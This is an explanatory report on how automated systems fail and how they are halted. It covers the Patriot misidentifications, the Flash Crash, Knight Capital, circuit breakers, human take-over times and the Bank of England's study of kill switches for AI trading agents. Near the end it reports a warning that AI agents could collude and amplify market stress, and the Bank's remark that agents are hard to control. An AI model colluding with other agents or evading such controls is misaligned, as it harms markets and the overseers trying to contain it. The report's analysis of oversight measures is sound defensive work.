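The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March. The system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack and had little time to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident report found several causes. The classification criteria were too broad, the aircraft's identification signal probably wasn't working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had also been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the report, the system would probably have reclassified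 the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. However, waiting might have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile.

On 2 April, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the commander had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched once the launchers were ready. Someone in charge of such a system has to know both what it is doing and what it will do next.

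A third incident came closer to two systems reacting to each other. On 24 March, the pilot of a US F-16 received a warning that a hostile radar was tracking him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange went no further.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With some 60 batteries deployed, the system had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. At one dangerous error per million observations, two million observations would produce two errors on average. Even a very low error rate can therefore be too high when real targets are rare.

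### Competing loops and single faults

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Interaction between systems | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | A very large automated sale | 13 minutes from the start of the sale to the low | Strong: programs reacted to prices and volumes that other programs had changed | An automatic five-second pause, followed by the return of buyers |
| Knight Capital | One server missed in an update | $10 million lost per minute for 45 minutes | The fault needed none | Staff, after 45 minutes |
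| Associated Press tweet | False news | A 1% fall in about three minutes | Uncertain | Denials by the news agency and the White House |
| Patriot | Friendly aircraft classified as missiles | Very little time to decide | None between opponents in the two fatal cases | Nobody stopped the two fatal engagements |

Only the Flash Crash clearly involved a loop between competitors. Knight's failure and the two fatal Patriot engagements were single faults that automated systems acted on quickly. The tweet misled many traders at once, perhaps with some feedback between them.

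These failures call for different remedies. If every other firm in the market had reacted half as strongly to price changes, Knight would still have bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake. Running Power Peg at a tenth of the speed would have cut the loss over the same 45 minutes to roughly $46 million. The earlier five-hour sale suggests that a slower seller would also have done less harm in the Flash Crash, but slower buyers might have made the crash worse. Runaway loops can also be slow, like the one between the two Amazon booksellers, which ran for several days.

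### Halts in individual shares

US exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares in June 2010. The first version of the rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule applied only from 9:45 a.m., so it gave no protection in the first 15 minutes of the Knight episode. It also took effect only after a bad trade, so one mistaken order could halt a share that was otherwise trading normally.

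Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the single-stock circuit breakers from 2013. It blocks trades outside a moving price band, which prevents trades at one cent like those in the 2010 flash crash. It can still miss a fall that takes several minutes, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

The rule had a difficult test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell steeply at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). Some securities reopened and stopped again several times. With many of the underlying shares paused or not yet open, traders struggled to value the funds, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. A halt that protects one share can therefore remove a price that traders need to value another. The exchanges later changed how the bands work at the opening.

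### Halts that speed up selling

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about seven minutes. On 7 January the index hit the 5% limit within 15 minutes of the opening and the 7% limit within about two minutes of resuming. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. It said the breaker had drawn prices towards the limit, which economists call a magnet effect, but had not been the main cause of the slump.

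Suppose a fund needs cash today and the index is down 5%. If trading stops for the day when the fall reaches 7%, the fund won't be able to sell again until tomorrow, so it sells now, even if it would otherwise have waited for a better price. Other investors do the same, and their sales bring the halt nearer. In Richardson's equations, the approaching halt raises every investor's gain. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, derives the same effect in an economic model, where the breaker makes prices more volatile as they near the limit and more likely to reach it.

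China's experience doesn't show how large this effect is, because investors were already worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices rose on 8 January, the first day without the circuit breaker, but fell by about 5% on the next trading day. Individuals did most of the trading, so the episode is better evidence of how people behave than of how programs do.

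The US market-wide breaker has a better record. It stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, after falls of 7%. The market did not reach the next limit, at 13%, on any of those days. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The US breaker probably did better partly because its first two limits are six percentage points apart, whereas China's were two points apart. Reaching the second US limit also only pauses trading for another 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, so investors had less reason to fear being unable to sell.

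### How well people intervene

A supervisor has to notice a problem, work out what is wrong and choose a response. Experiments on automated driving offer some of the best measurements of how long this takes, because researchers can time the moment when a person takes back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they were looking at or holding something else.

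Urgency can make people's responses worse, though. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally responded worse. Both groups had a clear alarm and a familiar task. Knight's staff had neither, which helps explain why they needed 45 minutes and chose an action that made the fault worse.

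More practice may not fix overreliance on automation. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier research and concluded that both novices and experts rely too heavily on automated aids and that training or instructions don't prevent it. The Patriot crew's training had encouraged that reliance.

A mistake at the bank Citigroup allows a direct comparison between warnings and automatic limits. In May 2022, a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK regulators' 2024 penalty notices, automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The bank's system also displayed 711 warning messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible and the trader could dismiss them all at once. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading program, which had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader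 cancelled the order. The trader had time to notice the mistake and prevent a far larger loss because the program spread its sales over the day. If it had sold everything at once, only the automatic limits would have reduced the loss.

A manual emergency stop therefore works best when the system does damage slowly, a clear alarm sounds and the right response is obvious. In a faster failure, the stop has to be automatic, with limits that people set beforehand.

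### No documented crash caused by AI agents

There is no documented case of AI agents causing a market failure in 2025 or 2026. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, treats a market meltdown driven by agents as something that could plausibly happen.

Investigators have found other explanations for recent disturbances. Shares of AI companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) attributes part of the fall to hedge funds reducing their borrowing. In South Korea, exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money amplified falls in share prices.

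Leveraged funds form a loop without any machine learning. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return on shares. It has $100 from investors, borrows another $100 and holds $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180 and the investors' part is worth $80. The fund should now hold only $160 of shares, so it has to sell $20 worth into a falling market.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have similar rules, which automatically close the positions of traders whose collateral has fallen too far. When prices fell on 10 October 2025, these rules helped to close more than $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass.

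The absence of a documented case is limited evidence that AI agents have played no part in a market fall, because investigators could miss their involvement. Even the London exchange's complete message records don't show what kind of program sent each order. But AI agents may also have had too little trading authority so far to cause a fall.

### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, MNI). The parliamentary committee that heard him later accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her *Response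 to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* on 1 April 2026. The Bank was already running simulations focused on "herding", in which many agents make the same trade at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

The Bank's main statement on an emergency stop came in Breeden's speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents responded similarly to the same trigger, they could amplify volatility in a crisis. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for everything an agent does.

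Breeden then described simulation work with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. This work could examine whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", and whether designers can build public policy goals into an agent's objectives. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed kill switches among the measures the Bank of England was considering, but in the speech Breeden raised the need for such a mechanism only as a research question and proposed no design.

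Concern grew in the autumn, when Hall warned of agents that collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's November record added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups, and called for access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing.

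Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank still considered the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22% and had broad autonomy at 2%. These figures cover all financial services, so the share of firms that let an agent trade freely may be even smaller.

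### What an emergency stop would have to settle

The Bank has not said what would trigger a market-wide stop, and a fall in prices may not be a sufficient test. Breeden spoke of faulty models, but prices also fall when bad news is true, and an exchange can't tell which is the cause from prices alone. A published threshold could also prompt selling, as it may have done in China. If the Bank kept the threshold secret, firms could not account for it when testing their agents.

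It is also unclear whether a stop should apply to all traders or only to AI agents. Stopping only AI agents would leave other buyers in the market, but the exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter notes that institutions still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Stopping all traders would avoid the need to identify agents, but it would also remove the other buyers.

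Like the Q-learning investors in the fund, agents may go on selling after a pause if nothing else has changed. A longer pause would give people time to correct a false report or switch off a faulty agent, but it would also keep investors from getting cash they need.

UK and EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that cancels all their unfilled orders at once. This suits a fault like Knight's, where one firm needs to stop. But in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, hundreds of separately owned agents sold within four minutes, each doing roughly what its owner would have expected. No owner would have had an obvious reason to use a kill function, and a regulator would have had to reach them all within those four minutes.
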